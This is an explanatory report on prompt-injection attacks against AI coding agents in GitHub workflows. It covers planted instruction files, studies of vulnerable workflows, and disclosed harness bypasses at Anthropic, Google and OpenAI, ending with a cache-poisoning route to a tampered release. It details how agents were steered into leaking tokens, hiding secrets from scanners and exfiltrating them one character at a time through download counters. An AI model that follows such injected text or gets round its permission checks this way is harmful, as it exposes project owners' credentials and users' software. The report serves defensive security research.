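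The researchers call the 496 cases "exploitable under our threat model", in which the attacker is an outsider, or a user with few privileges, who can write text such as issues and comments. In each confirmed case, this person's text can reach a sensitive operation without an effective guard to stop it. This doesn't show that the model would obey, because TaintAWI's analysis assumes the attacker can influence the model, and in practice a model may refuse. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that missing secrets, failed runs or a repository's own policies can make a path that looks open in the file hard to exploit.

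The severity varies too. In 391 cases, the affected operation was a write to GitHub or another call to its API, which may do no more than post an unwanted comment. Shell commands or other tools were involved in 307 cases. These categories do not distinguish workflows that hold a publishing token from those that can only relabel issues, so 496 is not the number of ways an attacker could tamper with a release.

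### What the 3.7% measures

Dividing 496 by 13,392 gives a confirmed share of about 3.7%. This estimates how often a public GitHub workflow that uses one of the collected AI actions has a flaw that TaintAWI can detect and a reviewer will confirm. It does not measure the share of all pipelines that are vulnerable, since most don't use AI, or the chance that an attack on a given project would succeed.

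The true share of flawed workflows could be higher, and not only because TaintAWI is known to have missed some cases. The collection leaves out workflows that start an agent with an ordinary command instead of one of the listed actions. TaintAWI also looks for outsiders' text that the workflow itself puts into the prompt. By its rules, a workflow that passes only an issue number and leaves the agent to fetch the text would normally raise no prompt-to-agent alert. Wang and colleagues recommend this arrangement, with constrained commands for fetching, as a safer pattern, but Daelman's tests cast doubt on it. He reports that when a project had opened Claude Code to all users, an attacker who could start the workflow could almost always get it to leak a privileged token, even if Claude had collected the text with its own tools. A project that follows the advice may therefore avoid the alert but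 still have the flaw.

On the other hand, many of the flawed workflows probably don't matter to anyone. Of the 343 previously unknown cases, 156 were in repositories with no stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and no record of a successful workflow run. Abandoned experiments may be just as common among the workflows without the flaw, so the share of flawed workflows in active projects could be above or below 3.7%.

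### What happened when maintainers heard

Wang and colleagues prioritized the other 187 previously unknown cases. For 102 of them, the repository had no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities, so the researchers withheld the technical details and first asked the maintainers to set one up. They formally reported the remaining 85.

The researchers had received 26 responses by the time they wrote the paper. Maintainers had fixed 21 of the flaws and accepted three more as valid. The researchers list the other two, in OpenAI's issue labeler for Codex and Google's example workflow, only as acknowledged, though Google later updated its workflow. Eleven of the 26 cases were in repositories with more than 1,000 stars, so the flaw was not limited to hobby projects.

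Maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the 187 prioritized cases, which is 13% of the total but 92% of the 26 cases that drew a response. These responses support the researchers' judgement of what counts as a flaw, though maintainers who disagreed may not have replied. The other 161 cases had drawn no response, and for many of them the maintainers had not yet received the details needed to fix the workflow.

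## Instruction files taken from unreviewed contributions

TaintAWI flags workflows that insert an outsider's text into a prompt. An outsider's text can also reach an agent through a file that the harness loads automatically, even if the workflow never references it. Anyone who can open a pull request can supply such a file.

### Why agents trust these files

A coding agent starts each session with no information about the project, so developers keep guidance in a file in the repository. The file is called CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex and GEMINI.md for Gemini CLI. Almanac's file might include instructions for running the tests and a warning against editing the leap-year tables by hand. The harness loads the file automatically so that nobody has to repeat the guidance. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads these files before doing any work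 and looks for the project's own guidance from the top folder down.

On a developer's own machine, the instruction file usually comes from the developer or a colleague, but in a pipeline it may come from a stranger. An agent that reviews a pull request needs the proposed code, and under the `pull_request` trigger the standard checkout step copies a trial merge that includes the contributor's changes. Suppose a stranger corrects a typo in Almanac's documentation and adds a CLAUDE.md in the same pull request. The stranger's file is then in the runner's working folder, where the maintainers' own would be. The harness identifies the file by its name and location, so it loads the stranger's text as the owner's guidance before the review begins.

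Isbarov and colleagues say that such a file arrives at "operator" trust, while the title and body of a pull request arrive at "user" trust. The difference is mostly in how the text is presented to the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message right after the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. Anthropic also describes the file as context, not enforced configuration, so the model can disregard it. But in its GitHub action, Anthropic told the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, and developers have trained models to treat commands in pull request text with caution. An attacker who moves the same commands into the file avoids much of that caution.

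### Live attacks in throwaway repositories

GitInject, the framework Isbarov and colleagues released in June 2026 and revised in November, runs these attacks on GitHub itself. For each run, it creates a new public repository, adds a workflow and its secrets, and opens a malicious pull request or issue. GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any other project. GitInject then collects the logs, checks whether the attack worked, and deletes the repository.

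To detect a stolen credential, the framework checks for visible effects, such as a comment containing a token. An injected instruction can't influence that check, though it might influence a language model acting as a judge. The researchers needed such a judge for attacks on code reviews, which succeed when the agent fails to mention a flaw, and they read all of its verdicts themselves.

The GitHub experiments covered five workflows from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Six of the eleven attacks planted an instruction file, three to steal credentials and three to skew a review. The other five used the text of a pull request or issue. Not every attack suited every workflow, so the researchers tried 23 pairs of attack and workflow, running each pair five times on each model they tested. Fifteen pairs worked on at least one model.

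All seven combinations that used an instruction file worked, compared with four of the twelve that tried to steer the agent through ordinary text. The remaining four aimed only to run up the project's bill by submitting a pull request as long as GitHub allows, and all of them succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 cost the project $1.11 when it complied with such a request and still cost $0.32 when it refused.

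The table compares the two routes for the nine models. It leaves out the attacks through issues and the attacks on the bill.

| Model | Credential theft, pull-request text | Credential theft, instruction file | Skewed review, pull-request text | Skewed review, instruction file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
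| GPT-4o-mini | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| GPT-5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |

Of the nine models, only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, leaked a credential when the attack was in the pull-request text. Seven leaked one when the attack was in an instruction file. Among the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the contrast most clearly, because it resisted both attacks in the pull-request text and complied with both in the file.

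Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted the file attacks, which complicates the researchers' explanation. The original version of the paper argued that no amount of training could teach a model to reliably tell a legitimate project preference from a malicious one when both are in the same file. That seems right for requests an owner might actually make, such as leaving certain files to another reviewer. It is less convincing for credential theft, because hardly any owner wants an agent to post a token in a public comment, and a model can refuse to do that no matter who appears to be asking.

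### The same words by two routes

Several of the attacks in the table differ in more than their route. For example, the pull-request text aimed at Google's workflow targeted the Gemini API key, while the file attacks on that workflow also targeted the repository token. The researchers therefore ran a paired control with Gemini 3.1 Pro, placing the same instruction in the body of a pull request and, separately, in GEMINI.md. The attack succeeded in all five runs through GEMINI.md and in none of the five through the pull request. The researchers confirmed from the agent's log that the harness had loaded GEMINI.md as trusted memory before the review started.

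In the CARI experiment by Fu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely obeyed text in a debugging file, but in GitInject it followed a planted CLAUDE.md every time. For an agent to obey planted text reliably, the harness evidently has to present the file as guidance.

The agent could steal the repository token just by reading the copy that the checkout step leaves in the working folder by default and posting it in a comment. Google's workflow turned that default off, but a copy of the token remained in a temporary folder, and the planted GEMINI.md directed the agent there.

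The Gemini API key had better protection. Gemini CLI removes the key from the environment of every command it launches, so a command that only lists its own environment variables won't reveal it. However, the key remained in the process that launched the command, and the command could read it from there. The attack needed both this gap and the planted file, because the model would not take the necessary step when the request was in the pull-request text.

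### GitLab and Hugging Face

Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the file attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that also has pull requests. Both attacks worked on both platforms. This is expected, since loading a stranger's CLAUDE.md doesn't depend on anything specific to GitHub. But the test was small. It used only Claude Code, and the researchers wrote the two workflows themselves instead of taking them from a vendor's examples.

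GitHub and GitLab also had the same outcome on one route where Hugging Face had a different one, so the researchers warn against generalizing from three platforms. They make no claim about GitLab's own Duo agent, Bitbucket, Jenkins or self-hosted runners.

### Attacks that simulators miss

Most tests of prompt injection give the model simulated tools instead of a real pipeline and check which actions it tries to take, which is cheaper and easier to repeat. To find out what these simulations miss, Isbarov and colleagues adapted ten pipeline attacks for three well-known simulated benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. Combining the attacks with five models and two jobs, reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed test, gave 100 cases. Of these, 69 could run in all three simulators and had a matching result from a live pipeline.

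Fourteen of the 69 attacks worked on live runners. The best simulator detected four of those and the worst detected none. A real runner holds a token saved by the checkout step, keys in the environment of running programs, and a GitHub command-line tool that is already logged in. The simulators missed attacks because their shell had none of these. It returned an empty result or an error, so an agent could follow the attacker's instruction perfectly and still find nothing to steal.

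The percentages depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Six of the ten relied on things that exist only on a real runner, so the simulators could not have caught them, however the model behaved. The results therefore don't show that simulated benchmarks miss most prompt injections in general. Such benchmarks are still a poor basis for declaring a pipeline safe, though a simulator that included realistic credentials would presumably do better.

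Simulation can also overstate the risk. Two of the ten attacks work in a simulator but fail on a real runner, where the sandbox removes a variable or blocks outgoing connections. Separately, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an attack on a workflow in which Claude repairs failing tests. A pull request would add a test whose error message included a fake deployment step, and the agent would respond by moving a release tag to an unreviewed commit. The attack succeeded in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's fork, the job never ran, because it depended on a field that GitHub leaves empty for forks. A simulator would not normally reproduce that rule, so it would have shown a serious vulnerability.

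### How far the results carry

Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often an attack works. The researchers express this uncertainty with 95% Wilson score intervals, a standard method for proportions. When an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper limit is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96. For five runs, that is 3.84/8.84, or about 43%. An attack that scores 0/5 could therefore still work two times in five, and one that scores 5/5 could work only 57% of the time.

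This matters because an attacker can try again. An attack that works 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, but an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But every one of the more than fifty combinations of attack, workflow and model scored either 0/5 or 5/5. If many of the true rates were near 20% or 50%, some mixed scores would almost certainly have appeared, so most of the rates for these exact attacks are probably close to 0% or 100%. The scores are much weaker evidence about other wordings, which an attacker can try when a request fails.

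The vendors have since replaced all nine models. The resistance of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 gives some reason to expect the newer models to do better than the table suggests, but GitInject has no results for them.

Another limitation is that the researchers changed the trigger in Google's example workflow from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target`, because otherwise there would have been no API key for an outsider to steal. Google documents this option with a security warning, and the researchers consider it the natural choice for a project that wants automatic reviews of outside contributions. Even so, the theft of the Gemini key shows what can happen in a riskier setup than the one Google published.

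The Anthropic and OpenAI review workflows kept `pull_request`, which limits what an outsider could gain from them. In a public repository, the read-only token for a fork's run gives a thief little that isn't already public. The project's key for the model is normally a secret, which a fork's run doesn't receive, so a maintainer who wants an agent to review forks has to supply it some other way. According to Anthropic's *Security* guidance, only users with write access can start Anthropic's action by default. A maintainer can still ask Claude to look at a stranger's pull request, but doing so also brings in the stranger's files.

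### What the vendors changed

Isbarov and colleagues reported their findings to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but do not say how any of the companies responded. Anthropic and Google have both made relevant changes, but the most important ones came before the paper, and the public advisories credit other researchers.

Anthropic first fixed a more direct version of the same mistake. A file called `.mcp.json` lists programs that connect an agent to other services, and the action enabled every program listed in the checked-out copy. GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code Action* (2026) explains that a stranger could therefore run code on the runner by including such a file in a pull request, once a maintainer or an automatic trigger had started the action. The attack didn't depend on misleading the model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, since version 1.0.74 the action restores this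 file and the `.claude` settings folder from the pull request's target branch before it starts the agent. Changes to those files therefore affect the agent only after they are merged.

Anthropic later extended this protection to the CLAUDE.md in the repository's top folder. Planting a file there is the simplest form of the attack, and it should no longer reach any model if the copy of the action is up to date. The protection was in place by April 29, 2026, so GitInject's comparison of three Claude models is fair only if all three ran without it.

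Claude Code also loads CLAUDE.md files from subfolders, and the April protection did not cover those. An outside contributor, mahangu (2026), pointed this out in *fix*, a proposed change to the action that included code to restore them as well. It is unclear whether Anthropic adopted it. Anthropic's lower-level "base action", which some projects use to build their own workflows, does not restore any configuration.

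In its *Security* guidance, Anthropic advises projects that use `pull_request_target` to check out their own branch in the top-level folder and, if the agent needs a stranger's proposed files, to put those in a subfolder. This keeps the stranger's CLAUDE.md from loading at the start. But Anthropic also says that Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md when it reads files there, so the stranger's instructions may still load later.

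In April 2026, Google changed Gemini CLI so that unattended runs need explicit permission to trust a folder. Earlier versions automatically trusted the folder they ran in during unattended runs, and loaded its configuration and environment variables. GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) gives this flaw, together with a related one, the maximum severity score of 10. The advisory doesn't mention GEMINI.md, so it's unclear whether the change stops the attack in GitInject. It also tells projects that handle untrusted contributions to review Google's hardening advice and then turn trust back on, which leaves much of the protection to each maintainer.

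There appears to be no public record of OpenAI making a comparable change to how Codex loads AGENTS.md. GitHub's new restrictions on `pull_request_target` reduce the number of runs in which an outsider's file can be present alongside a project's secrets, but the harness still determines whose instructions the agent receives.

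## Failures in the agents' own permission checks, vendor by vendor

A stranger's issue can still steer the model even if the harness loads only the maintainers' own instruction file. The harness then controls what the agent may do. In an unattended pipeline, it has to approve or deny every request using rules its vendor wrote in advance.

### What the harness has to settle alone

Permission rules for commands mostly check the command's text. The harness checks that a command starts with a permitted name and has no punctuation that would attach a second command. But the permitted program interprets its own options, and an innocent-looking option may make it start another program.

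An agent that can read any file on a Linux runner may be able to read the project's API keys. Linux presents every running program as a set of files, and one of them contains the program's environment variables, which may include the keys.

Secrets are hard to isolate because the harness needs the model's API key. Isbarov and colleagues stole the harness's copy of the key and the repository token that the checkout step saves on disk.

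A list of approved sites keeps the agent from contacting an attacker's server, but the agent can still leak data through an approved site that the attacker can read. GitHub is always such a site for an agent that comments on issues.

### Comment and Control

In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, published in April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan describes three attacks in which an agent took its instructions from a GitHub page and posted stolen credentials back to GitHub. He named the method "Comment and Control" because GitHub takes the place of the outside "command and control" server that attackers use to direct malware. Guan first found the pattern in an Anthropic product, then tested other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

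Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review is an action that looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests. It inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt, set no limits on the agent's tools and gave the agent's commands all of the job's environment variables. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to list the running programs and their environment variables. Claude did so, and the action posted the list, including the Anthropic API key and the repository token, as a finding in its review.

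Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, and paid Guan $100. It also said that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". To fix the flaw, Anthropic blocked the one command Guan had used and added warnings to the documentation. Guan points out that other commands can read the same variables, so the fix is too limited for a flaw rated so severe. However, a run for a fork's pull request gets no secrets by default, and Guan demonstrated the theft in his own test repository. A stranger could have repeated it only in a project that had made its secrets available to such runs.

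Google's action put an issue's title, body and comments into Gemini's prompt. The attackers opened an issue and added increasingly insistent comments until the agent publicly posted its own API key. Google paid $1,337. Daelman had reported a very similar result from Google's own workflow in December 2025.

GitHub's Copilot agent was a harder target. A maintainer assigns it an issue, and it writes a pull request in response. Guan hid his instructions in an HTML comment, so the maintainer saw only a harmless request. Besides whatever resistance the model had, GitHub had built three protections into the agent's surroundings, and the attack got past them all:

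- Copilot removed sensitive variables from the shell that ran the agent's commands. The programs that had launched the shell kept those variables, and the shell could read them there.
- GitHub scanned the agent's changes for text that looked like a credential. The instructions had the agent encode the text first, so nothing matched.
- A firewall allowed connections only to approved sites. GitHub was one of them, and the agent delivered the encoded file as part of its pull request.

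The file contained four credentials. GitHub at first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. He replied with parts of Copilot's code, which showed that GitHub had meant to keep these variables from the agent. GitHub then reopened the report, paid him $500, and described the problem as a known "architectural limitation".

In *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, Lyons (2026) reported for The Register that none of the three companies assigned a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) or published an advisory at the time. Many projects fix the version of an action they use and change it only when they hear of a reason to, so without a notice they may not update. Guan told Lyons he knew some users were still on a vulnerable version.

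Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of a single prompt injection pattern across three major agents. Daelman had already described the pattern in several vendors' products, so the claim is fair only if it refers to successful thefts.

### Who may start Anthropic's action

Anthropic's general-purpose action, Claude Code Action, has a write-access check that the security review lacked. On June 1, 2026, security researcher RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security disclosed a way to bypass it.

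The flaw was an exception for GitHub Apps, the accounts through which programs use GitHub. The check let in any account whose name had the ending GitHub gives to apps, whatever its permissions. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that anyone can register an app, install it on their own repository and use it to open issues in any public repository, so the check also let in apps that the maintainers had not installed.

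In tag mode, the action responds when somebody mentions Claude, and in agent mode, it runs a prompt that the maintainers wrote in the workflow. Tag mode also checked that the account belonged to a human, which stopped the attack, but agent mode had no such check.

RyotaK worked out what this would have allowed an attacker to do to Anthropic itself, which used agent mode to sort issues in the Claude Code repository. Claude fetched each new issue with a tool. RyotaK's issue imitated an error message, and Claude responded as if the fetch had failed, running the commands in the message to recover. Fu and colleagues measured this weakness for error messages. Claude then read the job's environment variables and wrote them into the issue.

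The credentials a workflow uses to request a signed statement of its identity from GitHub were the most valuable variables, more so than the repository token. Anthropic's server accepts that statement and returns a token for the Claude app, which by default can write to the project's code and workflow files. An attacker could therefore gain control of the code even through a workflow whose own token could only edit issues.

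Anthropic ran a similar workflow in Claude Code Action's own repository. An attacker could have used it to put malicious code into the action. Projects that refer to the action by a general version label, as Anthropic's examples do, would have received the code once the attacker moved the label. RyotaK concludes that every repository using the action would have been compromised, which slightly overstates the risk because projects that pin an exact commit would have kept the old version.

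RyotaK reported the flaw on January 12, and four days later Anthropic fixed it by extending the check for a human account to agent mode. The flaw was disclosed months after the fix.

A second problem took longer. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues used a setting that admits everyone, like the one in Almanac's sorter. The documentation called the setting risky and advised using it only with very limited permissions, such as permission to write to issues. RyotaK showed that even this permission could lead to control of the repository if the project also used Claude in tag mode:

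1. A stranger's issue gets Claude to include the sorter's token in its summary of the run, which the action published by default.
2. The stranger waits until a maintainer opens an issue that mentions Claude.
3. Before Claude fetches that issue, the stranger uses the token to rewrite it.
4. The action has already approved the maintainer, so Claude treats the new text as the maintainer's and hands over the credentials for the more powerful token.

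Anthropic turned off the public summary by default and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after a run starts. It also began removing secrets from the environment of Claude's commands. It wrote a wrapper for the GitHub command-line tool that accepts issue numbers but not web addresses, because an agent could hide a secret in an address. RyotaK kept finding bypasses and Anthropic kept fixing them until April. Meanwhile, on February 17, an attacker exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline.

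Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 and paid him $3,800, plus $1,000 for the bypasses. These figures and the dates come from him, because Anthropic does not appear to have published its own account. He calls the company very responsive. He also says he has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands, and he advises against admitting everyone, even to a workflow with few permissions.

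Later, the rule about late edits failed too. Version 1.0.185 of the action can start when somebody labels an issue. It checks that this person has write access and leaves out comments newer than the trigger. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* reports that the two checks referred to different events. Somebody with GitHub's triage role, who can manage issues but not change code, could therefore get text into a run that had tools for writing to the repository. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* says that each check looked correct in isolation. Anthropic rated this flaw 7.5. It is narrower than RyotaK's because the attacker must already have a role in the project.

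### Three patches and three ways around them

Elad Meged of Novee Security gave the broadest comparison of vendors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He attacked agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories, with the default settings. Witts (2026) notes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore could not blame a customer's configuration. The fullest public account of the talk is *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes.

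Meged began with Claude Code Action in tag mode, where Anthropic chooses which tools to approve in advance. The approved tools included the Git commands that an agent needs to save and upload changes. Anthropic ran each command through 23 checks for suspicious punctuation and similar tricks, in case an attacker tried to smuggle something in. In Git's manual, Meged found an option that names a program for Git to run. A command using this option contained nothing that the checks looked for, so the harness approved it and Git started the program. In Anthropic's own Claude Code repository, this exposed every secret in the workflow.

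The notes describe an attacker who opens an issue and mentions Claude. They don't explain how the attacker would get past the write-access requirement, so it is unclear whether a stranger could have done this in a project with the usual settings.

Anthropic responded by removing most shell commands from the mode. Claude Code still had a built-in list of more than 40 commands that it treated as read-only and ran without asking. A second, shorter list restricted such commands to the project's folder. Both lists included a common command for printing a file, but only the first included one that prints a file in reverse order. Meged could therefore use the reverse-order command to read any file on the runner.

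Anthropic told Meged that this was outside its threat model, because it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to get data out. He found one in the public summary of each run, which RyotaK had also used. Meged read the file that holds the environment variables, and the action published the result in the summary. Anthropic closed that channel.

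Microsoft (2026) reached the same variables through another tool. Anthropic had already put Claude's shell commands in a sandbox without the secrets, but the file-reading tool ran inside the main program, which still had them. Claude would probably have refused to print an obvious API key, so Microsoft's researchers presented the task as a compliance review and had Claude leave off the start of the key. Leaving it off also hid the key from GitHub's secret scanner. Microsoft reported the gap on April 29, and on May 5, in Claude Code 2.1.128, Anthropic blocked the tool from reading the sensitive system files.

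The researchers first had a frontier model look for flaws from the outside, but an hour of automated analysis produced nothing useful. They succeeded after giving the model the action's source code and the agent's obfuscated code and directing the search themselves.

In his third round, Meged could still read files but had nowhere to send their contents. Claude Code's web-fetching tool normally requires permission before it contacts an unfamiliar site, but it made an exception for about 98 well-known sites so that agents could look up documentation. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see its download count. Just requesting a certain file there counts as a download.

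Meged created 64 repositories there, one for each character the secret could contain. The agent requested the file from the repository that stood for the first character, and Meged checked which counter had gone up. He then repeated this for each remaining character. Each request conveys one character, or six bits, so a 100-character key takes 100 requests. No request contains any part of the key, so a filter that searches outgoing traffic for credentials would find nothing.

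This flaw did receive an identifier, CVE-2026-54316. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), it affected versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, which fixed it. The exception covered every page on Hugging Face and overrode a project's list of permitted tools, so a maintainer who had carefully restricted the agent was still exposed.

The official record gives the flaw a score of 6.0, while the vulnerability tracker Intruder also lists a 9.1 under an older version of CVSS. Most of the gap comes from the higher score's assumptions that the attack needs no user action and that the attacker can alter data as well as read it. The second assumption is hard to justify because the flaw only leaks data.

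### Google's advisory covers two flaws

Reports on Google's agent differ on what Meged found. April reports describe a malicious configuration file, while August reports describe a command that reads secrets from the program that launched it. Both sets mention a severity score of 10, which makes the findings look like a single flaw.

Google's April 24 advisory, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), groups at least two permission-check failures under one number. The first is that Gemini CLI automatically trusts the folder where it runs. Novee reported, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026), that an outsider could make malicious content "load as Gemini configuration" and so run commands before the agent's sandbox started. Kovacs, in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks*, adds that the attack needed no prompt injection and no decision by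 the model.

The second flaw concerns the list of permitted commands. Unattended workflows often run Gemini CLI in a mode that approves every tool call, and in that mode the harness ignored which specific commands the list permitted. A project that allowed only the command for printing text had in effect allowed every command. To use this flaw, an attacker does have to persuade the model to run a malicious command.

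Google credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security without saying who found which flaw. Pillar Security attributes the folder flaw to Meged and the command-list flaw to Lisichkin, and says the score of 10 reflects Lisichkin's bypass. MITRE's record for CVE-2026-12537, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), came two months later and instead gives the 10 to the configuration-file flaw, the only one it describes. It credits Meged and Devansh Batham. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists the same flaw at 7.8 under an older version of CVSS. The command-list flaw does not appear to have its own CVE, so anyone who looks up only CVE-2026-12537 will miss it.

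The attack in Meged's talk is closer to Lisichkin's flaw than to the one in the CVE. It starts with an issue that any GitHub user can open. The agent's commands had a clean environment but could read the launching program's environment variables, the same gap as in GitInject. The list of commands should have prevented this, but according to the notes on the talk, the harness checked a command only when it registered the tool, and nothing constrained what ran later.

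Pillar's researchers followed the same path in practice. Using an issue in Google's Draco repository, they got the agent to publish its Gemini key and other credentials, which they deleted at once. They then turned to Gemini CLI's own repository. The maintainers had deliberately kept the repository token out of the agent's environment, but the checkout step had saved a copy on disk. Although that token couldn't change code, it could start a second workflow that could.

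Pillar tested the whole chain on copies of the workflows in its own organization, after relaxing the instructions that Google had given the model. The test shows how far an attacker could get once the agent complied, but it is weak evidence of how hard Gemini was to persuade. The attack on Draco is better evidence of that. Pillar reports that the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, and that Pillar's text worked because it never mentioned secrets.

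Google disabled the workflow in several repositories on April 17, the day after Pillar's first report. Gemini CLI has enforced the list of permitted commands in automatic mode since version 0.39.1, which also brought the change to folder trust. Google's action runs the latest version of Gemini CLI unless a project specifies another, so many users will have received the fix without doing anything. But Pillar warns that any permitted command that can read files still exposes any secrets on the machine.

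The finding is also relevant to the sorter that Daelman attacked in 2025, whose harness supposedly allowed only four shell commands. If that workflow ran in the automatic mode, like the ones Pillar examined, the list may have restricted nothing. Pillar has since traced another route, and *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how an issue on Gemini CLI could lead to one of Google's cloud projects.

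### Two agents in one folder at OpenAI

OpenAI had taken more care to separate text written by strangers from the credentials. In its workflow for spotting duplicate issues in the Codex repository, one agent read and classified the issue without a GitHub token. An ordinary program then checked the classification. If it passed, a second agent started with a token and applied the label.

However, both agents worked in the same folder, so an attacker could file an issue instructing the first agent to write an AGENTS.md file there. The classification was still correct and passed the check. The second agent, which had the token, then loaded the file as guidance from the project's owner.

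According to the notes on Meged's talk, the first agent had no tools, but that can't be quite right if it could write a file. Presumably it had no access to GitHub but could still change the folder. The weakness is easy to overlook because the workflow did check the first agent's expected answer. Nobody had considered that the agent could also pass on output through the folder.

OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs, each with a fresh copy of the repository, and made the sandbox read-only. It also added AGENTS.md to the files that Codex prevents the agent from changing. That protection would not stop an AGENTS.md that arrives in a stranger's pull request, because the file is already in the folder when Codex starts. The flaw does not seem to have a CVE, perhaps because much of it lay in OpenAI's own workflow rather than in a product that others install.

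### A label in one place and power in another

Meged argues that in each of his findings, one component decides that something is safe, and another then acts on that decision with more power than the first accounted for.

| Agent | What one component accepted as safe | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first round | A Git command without suspicious punctuation | Git started a program that the command named |
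| Claude Code, second round | A command that only reads | The command read secrets outside the project's folder |
| Claude Code, third round | A well-known site | The site recorded the agent's requests in public counters |
| Gemini CLI | A command with a clean environment | The command read the secrets of the program that launched it |
| Codex | A correct classification from the first agent | The second agent obeyed a file that the first had written |

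In most of these cases the first component worked correctly. The Git command had no suspicious punctuation, and the classification was correct. Testing each component separately would not have revealed the problem. Meged advises reviewers to trace every label, such as "read-only" or "pre-approved", to whatever relies on it. Sometimes, however, the label was wrong. Gemini CLI's list of commands failed because the harness didn't enforce it.

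RyotaK's finding fits the pattern well, since the action treated any app account as trusted by the maintainers and then ran Claude with the project's permissions. Guan's first attack doesn't fit, because Claude Code Security Review put no limits on its tools, so there was no decision for another component to misinterpret. The pattern is also broad enough to cover Hardy's compiler from decades earlier, and how much the pattern shows about coding agents in particular is debatable.

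The vendors have patched everything Meged reported, according to Witts, but patching a harness doesn't fix workflows that other projects designed the same way. SC Media reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. For example, a project that copied OpenAI's arrangement of two agents in one folder has to separate them itself.

Command filters have also failed in agents from outside these three vendors. In the GuardFall research, an attacker could bypass the filters in 10 of 11 open-source agents, and Adversa AI's *Top AI Coding Agent security resources* (2026) puts the number of affected deployments at more than half a million.

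## From a hijacked agent to a poisoned release

Hijacking Almanac's sorter doesn't by itself let a stranger publish anything, because the PyPI token belongs to the release workflow and the sorter's runner disappears when its job ends. To reach Almanac's users, the attacker has to use that runner to get a credential that PyPI accepts. Known attacks have done this through a stolen write token, a build cache shared by both workflows, or test-release credentials that also work for real releases.

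### A stolen write token

An attacker who controls the sorter could use its overly broad repository token to add a few lines to the default branch, and the maintainers would then publish those lines themselves with the next release. In the elementary-data attack, the attacker started with a comment and used a token with write access to produce a poisoned package.

This route has drawbacks for an attacker. The token expires when the job ends, so the attacker must act while the sorter is running. The change also stays in the project's history, where somebody may notice it. Requiring a second person to approve every change would block it. A weaker token can still help the attacker indirectly. RyotaK showed that a token limited to issues was enough to rewrite a maintainer's request to Claude, and Pillar's researchers used a token without permission to change code to start a second workflow that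 had it.

Even if the maintainers notice their mistake and limit the token to reading code and labeling issues, the sorter still shares a cache with the release workflow. GitHub controls access to that cache through a separate token.

### Poisoning Almanac's cache

A cache entry is a bundle of files stored under a key. Almanac's key combines the name of the runner's operating system with a hash, or short fingerprint, of the file that lists the libraries the project needs. A workflow that requests the key gets the bundle. Because the hash doesn't cover the files in the bundle, a matching key is no evidence that they are genuine.

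Before June 2026, an attack on Almanac could have gone like this:

1. A stranger's issue gets the agent to start a program that the stranger wrote. The attack doesn't need the model after this.
2. The program works out which key the release workflow will ask for. The formula and the list of libraries are both in the public repository.
3. An entry with that key already exists, and GitHub doesn't allow anyone to overwrite an entry. The program therefore fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the least recently used entries to make room.
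4. The program saves its own bundle under the vacant key. The bundle contains the libraries Almanac needs, but one of them has extra code in it.
5. A maintainer later tags a new version. The release workflow restores the bundle and runs the altered library on a machine that holds the PyPI token.

At that point the attacker's code can change the package during the build, or send the token to the attacker, who can publish whatever he likes until somebody revokes the token. A maintainer who reviewed every line in the repository would find nothing wrong, because the attacker never touched the source code.

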